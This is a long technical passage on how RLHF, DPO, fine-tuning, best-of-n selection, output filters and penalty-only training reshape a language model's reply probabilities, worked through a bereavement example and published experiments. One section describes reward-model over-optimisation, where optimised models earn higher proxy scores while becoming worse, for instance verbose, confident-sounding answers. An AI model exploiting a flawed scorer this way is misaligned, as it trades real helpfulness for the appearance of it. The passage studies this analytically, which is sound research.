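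Some evidence suggests that the formula still describes trained models reasonably well. Since it multiplies a reply's old probability by a function of its reward, a reply can become common either because it was likely before or because people rate it highly. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) derive from this that, in large samples from a trained model, a higher average reward goes with a lower average log-probability under the old model. They found this trade-off in openly available models trained with RLHF. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward in one set of RLHF experiments grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

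### Direct preference optimisation

DPO uses the same formula in reverse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. It begins with the expression for the reward used above:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

If a model has reached the optimum, one can therefore recover the rewards from how much its probabilities have changed, up to the constant $\beta\log Z$. Calculating $Z$ would require adding up every possible reply, which is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z$ is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels. Replacing $p^*$ with the model in training, $q$, gives

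$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \beta\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} - \beta\log\frac{q(b)}{p(b)}.$$

Training then adjusts $q$ to make these probabilities fit the labelers' choices, using the same loss as for a reward model. In the bereavement example, the probability of the condolence rose from 5% to 55.0% and that of the narrative continuation fell from 50% to 27.4%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 2.4 and −0.6. Their difference is 3, the original difference in reward.

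DPO replaces the reward model but keeps RLHF's objective, so it still reweights replies rather than pruning them, even though *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to supervised learning. However, its loss depends only on the difference $d$, so training can reduce the loss while making both replies less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The probability then moves to other replies, including some that no labeler has compared.

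Training recipes in 2025 and 2026 often keep InstructGPT's first stage, fine-tuning on demonstrations, but use DPO for the preference stage and then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other language models also generate many of the demonstrations and preference judgments that OpenAI paid contractors to provide. The term "human feedback" therefore describes InstructGPT more accurately than it does many newer models.

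### What demonstrations add

In principle, RLHF can make an extremely rare reply common. With β = 0.02, a reply that starts with a one-in-a-million chance would reach 50% if its reward were only 0.28 higher than that of every other reply, which means people would need to prefer it just 57% of the time. In practice, training would probably never make it that common, because the model has to produce the reply before the reward model can score it.

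Hugging Face notes that PPO updates the model using only the current batch of the model's own replies. InstructGPT generated 256,000 replies to about 31,000 prompts during this training, or roughly eight per prompt. A reply with a 5% chance of being sampled would never appear for about two-thirds of those prompts, and a one-in-a-million reply would most likely not appear in the entire run. The limitation is somewhat less severe than these figures suggest, because a model that earns a high score for condolences after one message may become more likely to offer them after another.

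Demonstrations avoid the problem because a person writes the reply. A simplified model illustrates the difference. It has one adjustable score for each complete reply and uses a softmax to convert the scores into probabilities, with $q(y)$ the probability of reply $y$. SFT raises the score of a demonstrated reply in proportion to $1-q(y)$, so rare replies get the largest increases. Reinforcement learning, ignoring the KL penalty, changes a reply's score on average in proportion to $q(y)$ times the amount by which the reply's reward exceeds the average. For a one-in-a-million reply with a reward 3 points above average, these quantities are almost 1 for SFT and 0.000003 for reinforcement learning.

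SFT can therefore make once-negligible outputs common much more easily than reinforcement learning can, which violates the third mark of pruning. DPO shares some of this advantage because its preferred replies can come from a person or another model. But demonstrations provide less information about what makes a reply good. Chaudhari and colleagues describe SFT as copying desirable behaviour without an explicit account of the user's objective, which RLHF tries to infer from people's choices.

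InstructGPT used both demonstrations and human rankings. The demonstrations made direct answers more common, and most of the replies that labelers ranked came from models already trained on them. The old distribution in the RLHF formula is therefore that of the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, not GPT-3's. A reply that had a 5% chance when reinforcement learning began could have been far rarer in GPT-3, and comparing the model only before and after RLHF would miss that earlier increase.

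## Filtering and choosing among samples without retraining

A developer can also leave the model as it is and throw away unwanted output, either by banning words as the model writes or by scoring finished replies. Several of these methods also change the relative odds of the outputs they keep, so they are less clear cases of pruning than one would expect.

### Banning words

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested a word filter on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model that preceded GPT-3. The filter gave zero probability to every word on a public list of profanity and slurs. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each in half, and had the model continue each first half 25 times. Perspective API, the toxicity detector OpenAI later used on InstructGPT, scored the continuations, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The table gives the chance of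 at least one toxic continuation in 25.

| Method | After toxic openings | After non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Boosting non-toxic words | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |

This measure is severe, since an opening that leads to toxic text in less than 3% of samples will still fail about half the time. Even so, the filter achieved little, because people can insult or threaten each other without swearing, and a model trained on their writing can produce similar insults and threats. Boosting non-toxic words without banning any words worked slightly better on these openings, although the filter did better when the model wrote without an opening. Nobody will be able to repeat the test exactly after December 31, 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's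 last day.

A word filter also differs from strict pruning of whole replies because it can change the relative likelihood of the replies that remain. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a model's replies begin "What a" and half begin "I'm so". After "What a", the next word is a swearword 90% of the time and "day" 10% of the time. After "I'm so", it is always "sorry". "I'm so sorry" therefore makes up 50% of replies and "What a day" 5%. Discarding complete replies that contain the swearword would preserve that ten-to-one ratio. But a word filter blocks the swearword after the model has already written "What a", which leaves "day" as the only possible next word, so each reply then occurs 50% of the time.

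Tan and colleagues describe the same problem in top-k and nucleus sampling, two common methods that drop unlikely tokens at each step. In their experiments, these methods came close enough to filtering whole texts to substitute for it, so the distortion may usually be smaller than in this example.

A filter on finished replies avoids the problem if the software discards each flagged reply and draws again until one passes, which results in strict pruning. In the bereavement example, with a perfect joke detector, the software would need an average of 1.18 draws per reply shown, and the user would get the condolence 5.9% of the time. If the software replaced each joke with a fixed notice, the notice would appear 15% of the time and the condolence would stay at 5%.

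Developers still put such filters around post-trained models. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a classifier on the Singapore Government's AI Guardian platform that can check users' prompts and a model's replies. In one example, the classifier flags unsafe content involving local slang that the chatbot's safety training and a commercial filter had missed. The public may therefore be using a reweighted model with a filter that prunes its output.

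### Harmless text that filters block

Gehman and colleagues didn't count how much harmless text their filter blocked. However, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters, cites evidence that blocklists like theirs suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, as well as harmless mentions of body parts.

Classifiers judge more than single words, but they make related mistakes. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective API's toxicity scores rose with the likelihood that a text was in African American English. The correlations were weak (0.16 for the openings and 0.21 for their original continuations), and a correlation alone can't distinguish bias from real differences in the sample. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) gives a reason to suspect bias. In the datasets used to train toxicity detectors,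 the "toxic" label is often correlated with this dialect or with mentions of minority identities, whether or not the text is offensive. Language models steered by such data wrote worse continuations of African American English and mentioned minorities less often.

Newer models still have this problem. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of someone writing that coming out to their parents was the hardest and most freeing thing they had ever done. Two of the three language models shown acting as moderators, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged it. A filter that always flags such a sentence blocks it completely, however well it suits the conversation, while a reward model that made the same mistake would make it rarer.

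Filters also enforce different rules. The 2026 audit ran three guardrails (classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs) on 257,210 sentences that none of its pretraining filters had flagged. The guardrails classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of the sentences as unsafe. Over two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, whereas nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's concerned politically sensitive topics. Whoever writes the policy therefore strongly influences what counts as acceptable output.

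### Choosing the best of several replies

Best-of-n sampling can favour a good reply over a mediocre one, which filters can't do because they only reject. The model generates n replies to the same prompt independently, a reward model scores them, and the software shows the user only the highest-scoring one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability of each result. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than reply $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of n scores no higher than $y$ only if all n draws do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. If no two replies have the same score, the chance that the user sees $y$ is therefore

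$$p_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The condolence has the highest reward in the bereavement example, so $F$ is 1 and $F^-$ is 0.95. The probability of selecting it from $n$ samples is $1-0.95^n$, or about 19% for $n = 4$ and 56% for $n = 16$. The narrative continuation and the aside have equal rewards, and the table's figures are for software that breaks ties at random.

| Reply | Base model | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Reweighting, β = 1 |
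|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative continuation | 50% | 50.9% | 27.5% | 27.4% |
| Off-topic aside | 30% | 30.5% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Crude joke | 15% | 0.05% | almost 0% | 1.1% |
| Condolence | 5% | 18.5% | 56.0% | 55.0% |

Best-of-16 gives nearly the same result as the KL-penalised optimum, except that the joke practically disappears, because the user would see it only if all sixteen draws were jokes. But the odds between the narrative continuation and the condolence have also changed, and strict pruning would have left those odds unchanged. Although the software only discards samples, the replies that reach users follow a reweighted distribution.

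Best-of-n sampling still has the third mark of pruning, at least for moderate n. It can choose a reply only if the model draws it, so it can multiply the reply's probability by at most n. Best-of-16 could raise a one-in-a-million reply to at most 16 in a million, and raising it to 50% would take about 693,000 draws.

Best-of-n also uses only the order of the scores. If the condolence scored 0.01 points above the narrative continuation instead of 3, best-of-16 would still choose it 56% of the time, whereas reweighting with β = 1 would leave its probability at about 6%. Best-of-n is therefore effective when the scorer's order is right, but a tiny scoring error can decide which reply the user sees.

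The main drawback is that the model has to write sixteen replies for every one it delivers, and raising the condolence's chance to 95% would take 59. RLHF also takes a lot of computation, but the training happens once and each later reply needs only one sample. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a way to save some of this sampling computation by abandoning unpromising candidates early.

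### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Several earlier papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model as exactly

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound, which is 1.84 for n = 16. If each of the four replies in the bereavement example is a single text, the actual divergence is only 1.09, because the model keeps drawing the same few replies and the extra draws add less than they do in the formula. With only two equally likely replies, the actual divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

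The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to draw the same text twice. More precisely, n² times the probability of the most likely reply should be far below 1. Long replies usually meet this condition for small n, but one-word replies may not.

The same paper shows that a best-of-n reply beats a single draw from the base model at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. If there are no ties, the single draw is one of seventeen equally random replies, so it has one chance in seventeen of being the best. Going from n = 16 to n = 100 would raise the limit only to 99% and require more than six times as many samples.

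### Over-optimisation

More draws help only if the scorer is right about which reply is best. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when it is wrong. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO with no KL penalty, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

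At first both scores rose. Later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is what researchers call over-optimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and for reinforcement learning at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score kept rising up to a larger $d$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the curve than if they had fitted it after seeing all the results.

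Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. KL divergence therefore isn't a good way to compare how much the two methods have optimized. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although this may depend on the training settings.

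One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the sample with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a far higher proxy score than the sponge but a far lower gold score. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. Scores on single prompts don't follow the average curve, and the gold model evidently scores riddles imperfectly.

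Random error in the proxy can't explain the whole decline. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point better on average, so choosing higher scores still helps, only less than it appears to. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a typical result as verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Such answers may still sound conventional, so politeness alone doesn't show that the scorer is working.

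These were small models by current standards, and the experiment left out errors in human judgment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences instead of the gold score. For best-of-n, the practical problem is choosing n. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the benefit of different values of n from logged replies. The more cautious of its two rules picks the n whose estimated improvement is largest after allowing for uncertainty.

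### When selection matches training

The close match between best-of-16 and reweighting in the bereavement example depends on the invented rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a version that approaches the KL-penalised optimum in general. This version picks one of the n replies at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Here λ has the same role as β. As n grows, the KL divergence between the optimum and the method's output distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

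With λ = 1 in the bereavement example, this method would produce the condolence about 37% of the time for n = 16 and 52% for n = 100, compared with 55% at the optimum. It needs more draws than ordinary best-of-n because it sometimes passes over a condolence the model has already written, but it accounts for how much better one reply is than another.

Ordinary best-of-n is the best method by a different standard. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites a proof that it achieves the highest possible win rate against the base model for a given KL divergence. A win rate measures how often people prefer a reply, not by how much, whereas RLHF is meant to produce a high average reward. Both results assume the scorer's judgments are correct, so neither protects against a bad scorer.

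### Training on the selected samples

To avoid generating n replies every time, developers can fine-tune the model on the replies that best-of-n selects. In this method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes n replies to each of many prompts, a reward model picks the best one, and SFT trains the model to imitate it. Beirami and colleagues mention Meta's open model Llama 2 as an example.

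Suppose a developer does this with n = 16 for many messages like the bereaved user's. About 56% of the selected replies will be condolences, and almost none will be jokes. A model that learned to reproduce this distribution perfectly would offer condolences 56% of the time in a single draw, with no scorer or filter running. It would also rarely produce the jokes that the software used to discard.

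*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of this training makes the model only as good as best-of-n from the starting model. But the developer can repeat the training, drawing new samples from the improved model each time. With n = 4 and perfect imitation, the condolence's share of replies rises from 5% to 19% in the first round, 56% in the second and 96% in the third. Two rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as one round of best-of-16, because each reply the second round chooses among is already the best of four.

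Repetition also removes the limit on how much a rare reply can gain. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-4 would equal best-of-1,048,576 and raise the probability of a one-in-a-million reply to about 65%, if the first rounds included enough samples for the reply to appear. A procedure that only discards samples could therefore turn a very rare reply into the usual one. Ten rounds with an unchanged reward model would also favour its errors as strongly as choosing the best of a million replies.

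Another approach trains the model to work well with best-of-n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes methods that evaluate the model on the selected reply instead of its average draft. Such a model could do well despite writing some bad drafts if they came with a better chance of one excellent reply, so its unfiltered output might be less conventional than what users see.

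## Training on penalties alone

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model only on replies that scored well. A developer can instead train it only on replies to avoid. This is the form of feedback closest to pruning, because each signal marks one output for removal without rating the others. However, penalizing some replies also changes the relative probabilities of the rest, because a language model's probabilities come from a softmax.

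### One penalty step

Suppose again that a model has one adjustable score $z_y$ for each complete reply $y$, and that a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

To penalise a reply $b$, training moves the scores in the direction that lowers $\log p(b)$ fastest. Since $\log p(b) = z_b - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, its derivative is $1-p(b)$ with respect to $z_b$ and $-p(y)$ with respect to any other score $z_y$. A step of size $\eta$ against this gradient gives

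$$z_b \to z_b - \eta\,(1-p(b)), \qquad z_y \to z_y + \eta\,p(y) \quad \text{for } y \neq b.$$

The penalised reply's score falls, and each other reply's score rises in proportion to its own current probability. A reply that is ten times as likely as another gets ten times the increase. Strict pruning would need equal increases, since adding the same amount to two replies' scores leaves the odds between them unchanged.

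Here is the bereavement example after one step of size 1 that penalizes the crude joke. The multiplier is the exponential of the change in score.

| Reply | Before | Change in score | Multiplier | After the penalty | After strict pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative continuation | 50% | +0.50 | 1.65 | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Off-topic aside | 30% | +0.30 | 1.35 | 30.1% | 35.3% |
| Crude joke | 15% | −0.85 | 0.43 | 4.8% | 0% |
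| Condolence | 5% | +0.05 | 1.05 | 3.9% | 5.9% |

The condolence has become less likely although nobody penalised it. Its score went up, but the probabilities have to add up to one, so any continuation whose score was multiplied by less than the average of 1.35 became less likely. Strict pruning would have kept the narrative continuation ten times as likely as the condolence, but it is now nearly sixteen times as likely.

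Repeating the penalty makes this worse. Five such steps against the joke would reduce it to about one reply in 14,000. The narrative continuation would then make up 94% of replies and the condolence only 0.3%, so the bereaved user would almost never be consoled.

### Penalising common and rare replies

The outcome depends on how likely the penalised reply was. For a small step, the log-probability of any other reply $y$ changes by

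$$\eta\left(p(y) + p(b) - \sum_k p(k)^2\right).$$

The sum, 0.365 in the example, is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same reply. If the penalised reply has a probability above this, every other reply becomes more likely. If its probability is lower, like the joke's 15%, the rarest of the other replies become less likely.

Penalising the narrative continuation once, instead of the joke, would change the probabilities of the four replies to 32.4%, 43.3%, 18.6% and 5.6%. The condolence and the joke both gain a little, and the distribution becomes more even, whereas penalising the joke made it less even. A penalty on a common reply therefore increases variety, while a penalty on a rare one reduces it. Offensive replies to ordinary messages are presumably rare for most models, so a developer who penalises only those would mainly strengthen whatever the model already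 did most.

### The squeezing effect in preference training

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the squeezing effect. They prove that penalising one output of a softmax always raises the probability of the most likely other output. This also follows from the step above, because that output's score rises most. They also find that squeezing is generally stronger when the distribution is more sharply peaked and the penalised output is less likely. Both conditions are common in a language model, which puts most of its probability on a few next tokens.

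DPO pairs each penalty with a reward, which would prevent squeezing in the simplified model. Raising $\log p(a)$ for the preferred reply increases its score and lowers the others, while lowering $\log p(b)$ for the rejected reply does the opposite. The two effects on the remaining replies cancel, so the preferred reply would always gain probability. But a real reply is a sequence of tokens, each with its own softmax. Once the two replies diverge, the model predicts the rest of the rejected one in contexts that don't occur in the preferred one, so the penalties there have no matching reward.

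Ren and Sutherland trained small open models, with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, using SFT first and then DPO. At regular intervals, they measured the probability of many possible replies to 500 of the prompts, including the preferred and rejected replies, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and strings of random words. During DPO, all of these kinds of reply became less likely, even the preferred one. The probability of the rejected reply fell faster than that of the preferred reply, so the model was still learning to tell the two apart.

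The missing probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland took each preferred reply and, at every position, replaced the next token with the model's most likely one. The average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT had raised that of the preferred replies only from −130 to −90. They suggest that this could explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good reply, since nobody has rated them.

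As a remedy, they trained the model on the rejected replies as well as the preferred ones during SFT. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against an ordinarily trained one, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude 3 as the judge. This fits the derivation, because a rejected reply that is no longer rare causes less squeezing when DPO penalises it. A later paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), attributes squeezing to penalties that act along directions in which the loss curves steeply, and changes the optimisation method instead of the data.

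### When the preferred reply becomes rarer

A fall in the preferred reply's probability may do no harm if the lost probability moves to a paraphrase. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied when it moves to a worse reply instead. They call the fall likelihood displacement, and they showed it in about the simplest setting possible, where a model reads a statement and answers in a single token whether it agrees. After one round of SFT, they trained the model by DPO on one prompt, with one preferred and one rejected token.

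Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to other spellings of "yes", such as a lower-case version.

If the tokens' scores were independent, neither result could occur, because both tokens share one softmax here and the preferred one should gain probability. But a real model calculates its scores from vectors that represent the tokens, so the scores are not independent. The update depends on the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected one's. "No" and "Never" have much of their meaning in common, so subtracting one vector from the other can remove what they share and leave a direction that fits "Yes"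 better than "No".

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests. They had each model write two replies to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, then trained it by DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". Training lowered the refusal rate on these prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell similarly on prompts the researchers had held back from training.

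Training only on the 5% of pairs whose replies differed most, by a measure based on the model's internal representations, increased refusals instead of reducing them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less. The failure is hard to fit into a pruning account, because penalising one refusal weakened refusals in general even though nobody had rejected the idea of refusing. This happened because the network treats similar replies alike. The test was severe, with small models and many near-duplicate pairs. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

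### Learning mathematics from wrong answers

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of penalties, because a program can mark every answer right or wrong. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. One version learned only from its right answers, with a reward of +1, and another only from its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. Others learned from both, using either PPO or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem.

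The researchers then drew 256 answers to each test problem and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also counts problems that the model solves only rarely, so it falls if training removes unusual but correct solutions. AIME 2025 is a harder competition for American school students.

| Model learned from | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
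|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, penalties alone produced nearly all of the improvement in accuracy without reducing the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Rewards alone produced a similar improvement, but the model then failed to solve almost three times as many problems in 256 attempts as it had before training. With four attempts per problem, it already solved fewer than the untrained model. The AIME results are much weaker evidence because the test has only 30 problems. The difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

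Penalising wrong answers was also enough to bring out an ability that Qwen3-4B evidently had before training. The model can answer with or without a stretch of "thinking" first, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking turned off. Training on wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as the 94.5% it scored with thinking turned on. GRPO did equally well, but training on right answers alone didn't improve the model.

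### Why the penalties left variety intact

The penalty step derived above concentrates probability when it is applied to a rare reply, yet the penalised model's outputs stayed about as varied as the base model's. The main difference from Ren and Sutherland's experiment is the source of the bad replies. Ren and Sutherland took theirs from a fixed dataset, and the model would hardly ever have written them, whereas Zhu and colleagues penalised answers the model had just written. A reply drawn from a model has, on average, a probability equal to the sum of squares in the formula above, which is the level at which a penalty stops making the rarest alternatives less likely. Many of the penalties therefore fall on common mistakes, which spreads probability out.

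Three other features helped. Most of the tokens in a wrong answer are ordinary words and correct algebra that the model predicts with near certainty, and the factor $1-p(b)$ makes the penalty on such tokens tiny. The penalties also stop once the model stops making mistakes, whereas rewards for right answers continue for as long as it gives them. Finally, the model was already right in 63% of its attempts on MATH, so the most likely alternative to a wrong answer was often a right one. In the bereavement example, penalties alone would push the model towards continuing the story, which is the most likely alternative to the joke.

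Penalties and rewards are equivalent in theory. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for right answers by the same amount. If training could average over every answer the model might write, weighted by its probability, the two objectives would have identical gradients. The gap in the table must come from the details of real training, such as sampling only eight answers per problem. A reward makes the right answers in the sample more likely and other right answers less likely, so chance differences between them can grow as training continues. A penalty on a wrong answer raises the scores of all the right answers, including those the model didn't write.

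Even with perfect averaging, equally good replies wouldn't keep their old odds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when training maximises the average reward of a softmax, the odds between replies $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a$ is a reply's reward minus the current average. Take two right answers with probabilities of 40% and 10%, a reward of 1 each, and wrong answers worth 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both right answers have $a = 0.5$ and the rate is 0.2 − 0.05. The more common answer pulls ahead although the check considers them equal. Sinha and colleagues fix this by dividing each reward by how often the outcome occurs. In a test on a grid with four equally good destinations, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, and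 the corrected version found all four.

A KL penalty would also limit changes in the relative odds of equally rewarded replies. Zhu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their penalty-only runs because the results were better without it. Those runs were also short. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on penalties alone, but not when they included right answers at one-tenth weight. So penalties alone preserved variety for a while in a model that was already good at the task.

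Applying this to manners is harder, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. As Zhu and colleagues point out, RLHF often subtracts the average score of a batch, so the same reply can count as good in one batch and bad in another. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a blog post, gives the example of a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. If the model writes "wedding" first, the expected reward becomes 1, so "party" falls below it and becomes less likely. In the post's calculation, the probability of "wedding" goes from 50% to 88% in four steps and keeps rising, although "party" also earns a positive reward. Readers replied that the effect depends on how the example estimates the expected reward, and one co-author later doubted that RLHF was the main reason language models are repetitive. The example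 still shows how feedback can penalise an acceptable reply for scoring slightly below average.

### Whether the right answers were there all along

The pass@k results are also relevant to the third mark of pruning, that answers that were very rare before training do not become common. If reinforcement learning only selects among answers the base model already gives, the base model should be able to solve every problem the trained model can, given enough attempts.

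In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. They found that the trained models' solutions already lay within what the base models could produce, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did add new ways of reasoning. Distillation is a kind of SFT, so this result fits the earlier discussion of gradients, which suggested that demonstrations can introduce a rare reply far more easily than rewards can.

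The model that Zhu and colleagues trained with GRPO followed the usual pattern. On MATH, it scored 13 percentage points above the base model with one attempt, matched it with eight, and scored 1.4 points below it with 256. Training that lost solutions without any gain would look much like pruning.

But pass@256 is an imprecise measure of what a model can solve. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has only a 23% chance of counting as solved after 256. If training raised the success rate to 5%, the trained model would almost certainly solve it, and the solution would appear to be new even though the base model could already produce it. Large numbers of attempts can also overstate the base model's ability, because pass@256 checks only the final number and not the reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would also get any given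 problem right within 256 tries about 23% of the time.

A theoretical argument also supports the selection view. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a family of these methods can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. GRPO illustrates this because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so if all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. No answer's probability is exactly zero, so in practice progress depends on whether a correct answer turns up during training.

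### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If training only makes the model's better answers more frequent, it might be possible to get the same benefit without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing answers from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution:

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{Z}.$$

Raising each answer's probability $p$ to a power α above 1 makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. This reweights the answers using the model's own log-probability as the reward, since $p^4$, for example, is $p$ times $e^{3\log p}$. It uses no ratings and no answer checker. Karan and Du report that a single answer drawn this way was about as good as one from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

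Since $Z$ is again impractical to calculate, they approximate the distribution by revising drafts. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), a follow-up, describes the procedure. The software picks a point in a draft, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text to which the model assigns a high probability. The original method chose the cutting point at random, and the follow-up cuts where the model's prediction of the next token is least certain.

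The result has not held up well in a later test on a different model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) includes a rerun on Qwen3-4B-Base with α = 4. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 9.6% with ordinary sampling to 13.8%, but always choosing the most likely next token, which takes far less compute, already gave 13.3%. On 90 problems from earlier years, accuracy stayed at 10.0%. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The gain from sharpening apparently depends on the model, though a test on one small model isn't enough to be sure.

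Sharpening can work only where the most likely answers tend to be right. In the bereavement example, α = 4 would change the original percentages to 87.9% for the narrative continuation, 11.4% for the aside and 0.7% for the joke. The condolence would appear about once in 11,000 replies. Sharpening alone can't make a base model polite unless the model was already polite more often than not.

### Longer training and the results from 2026

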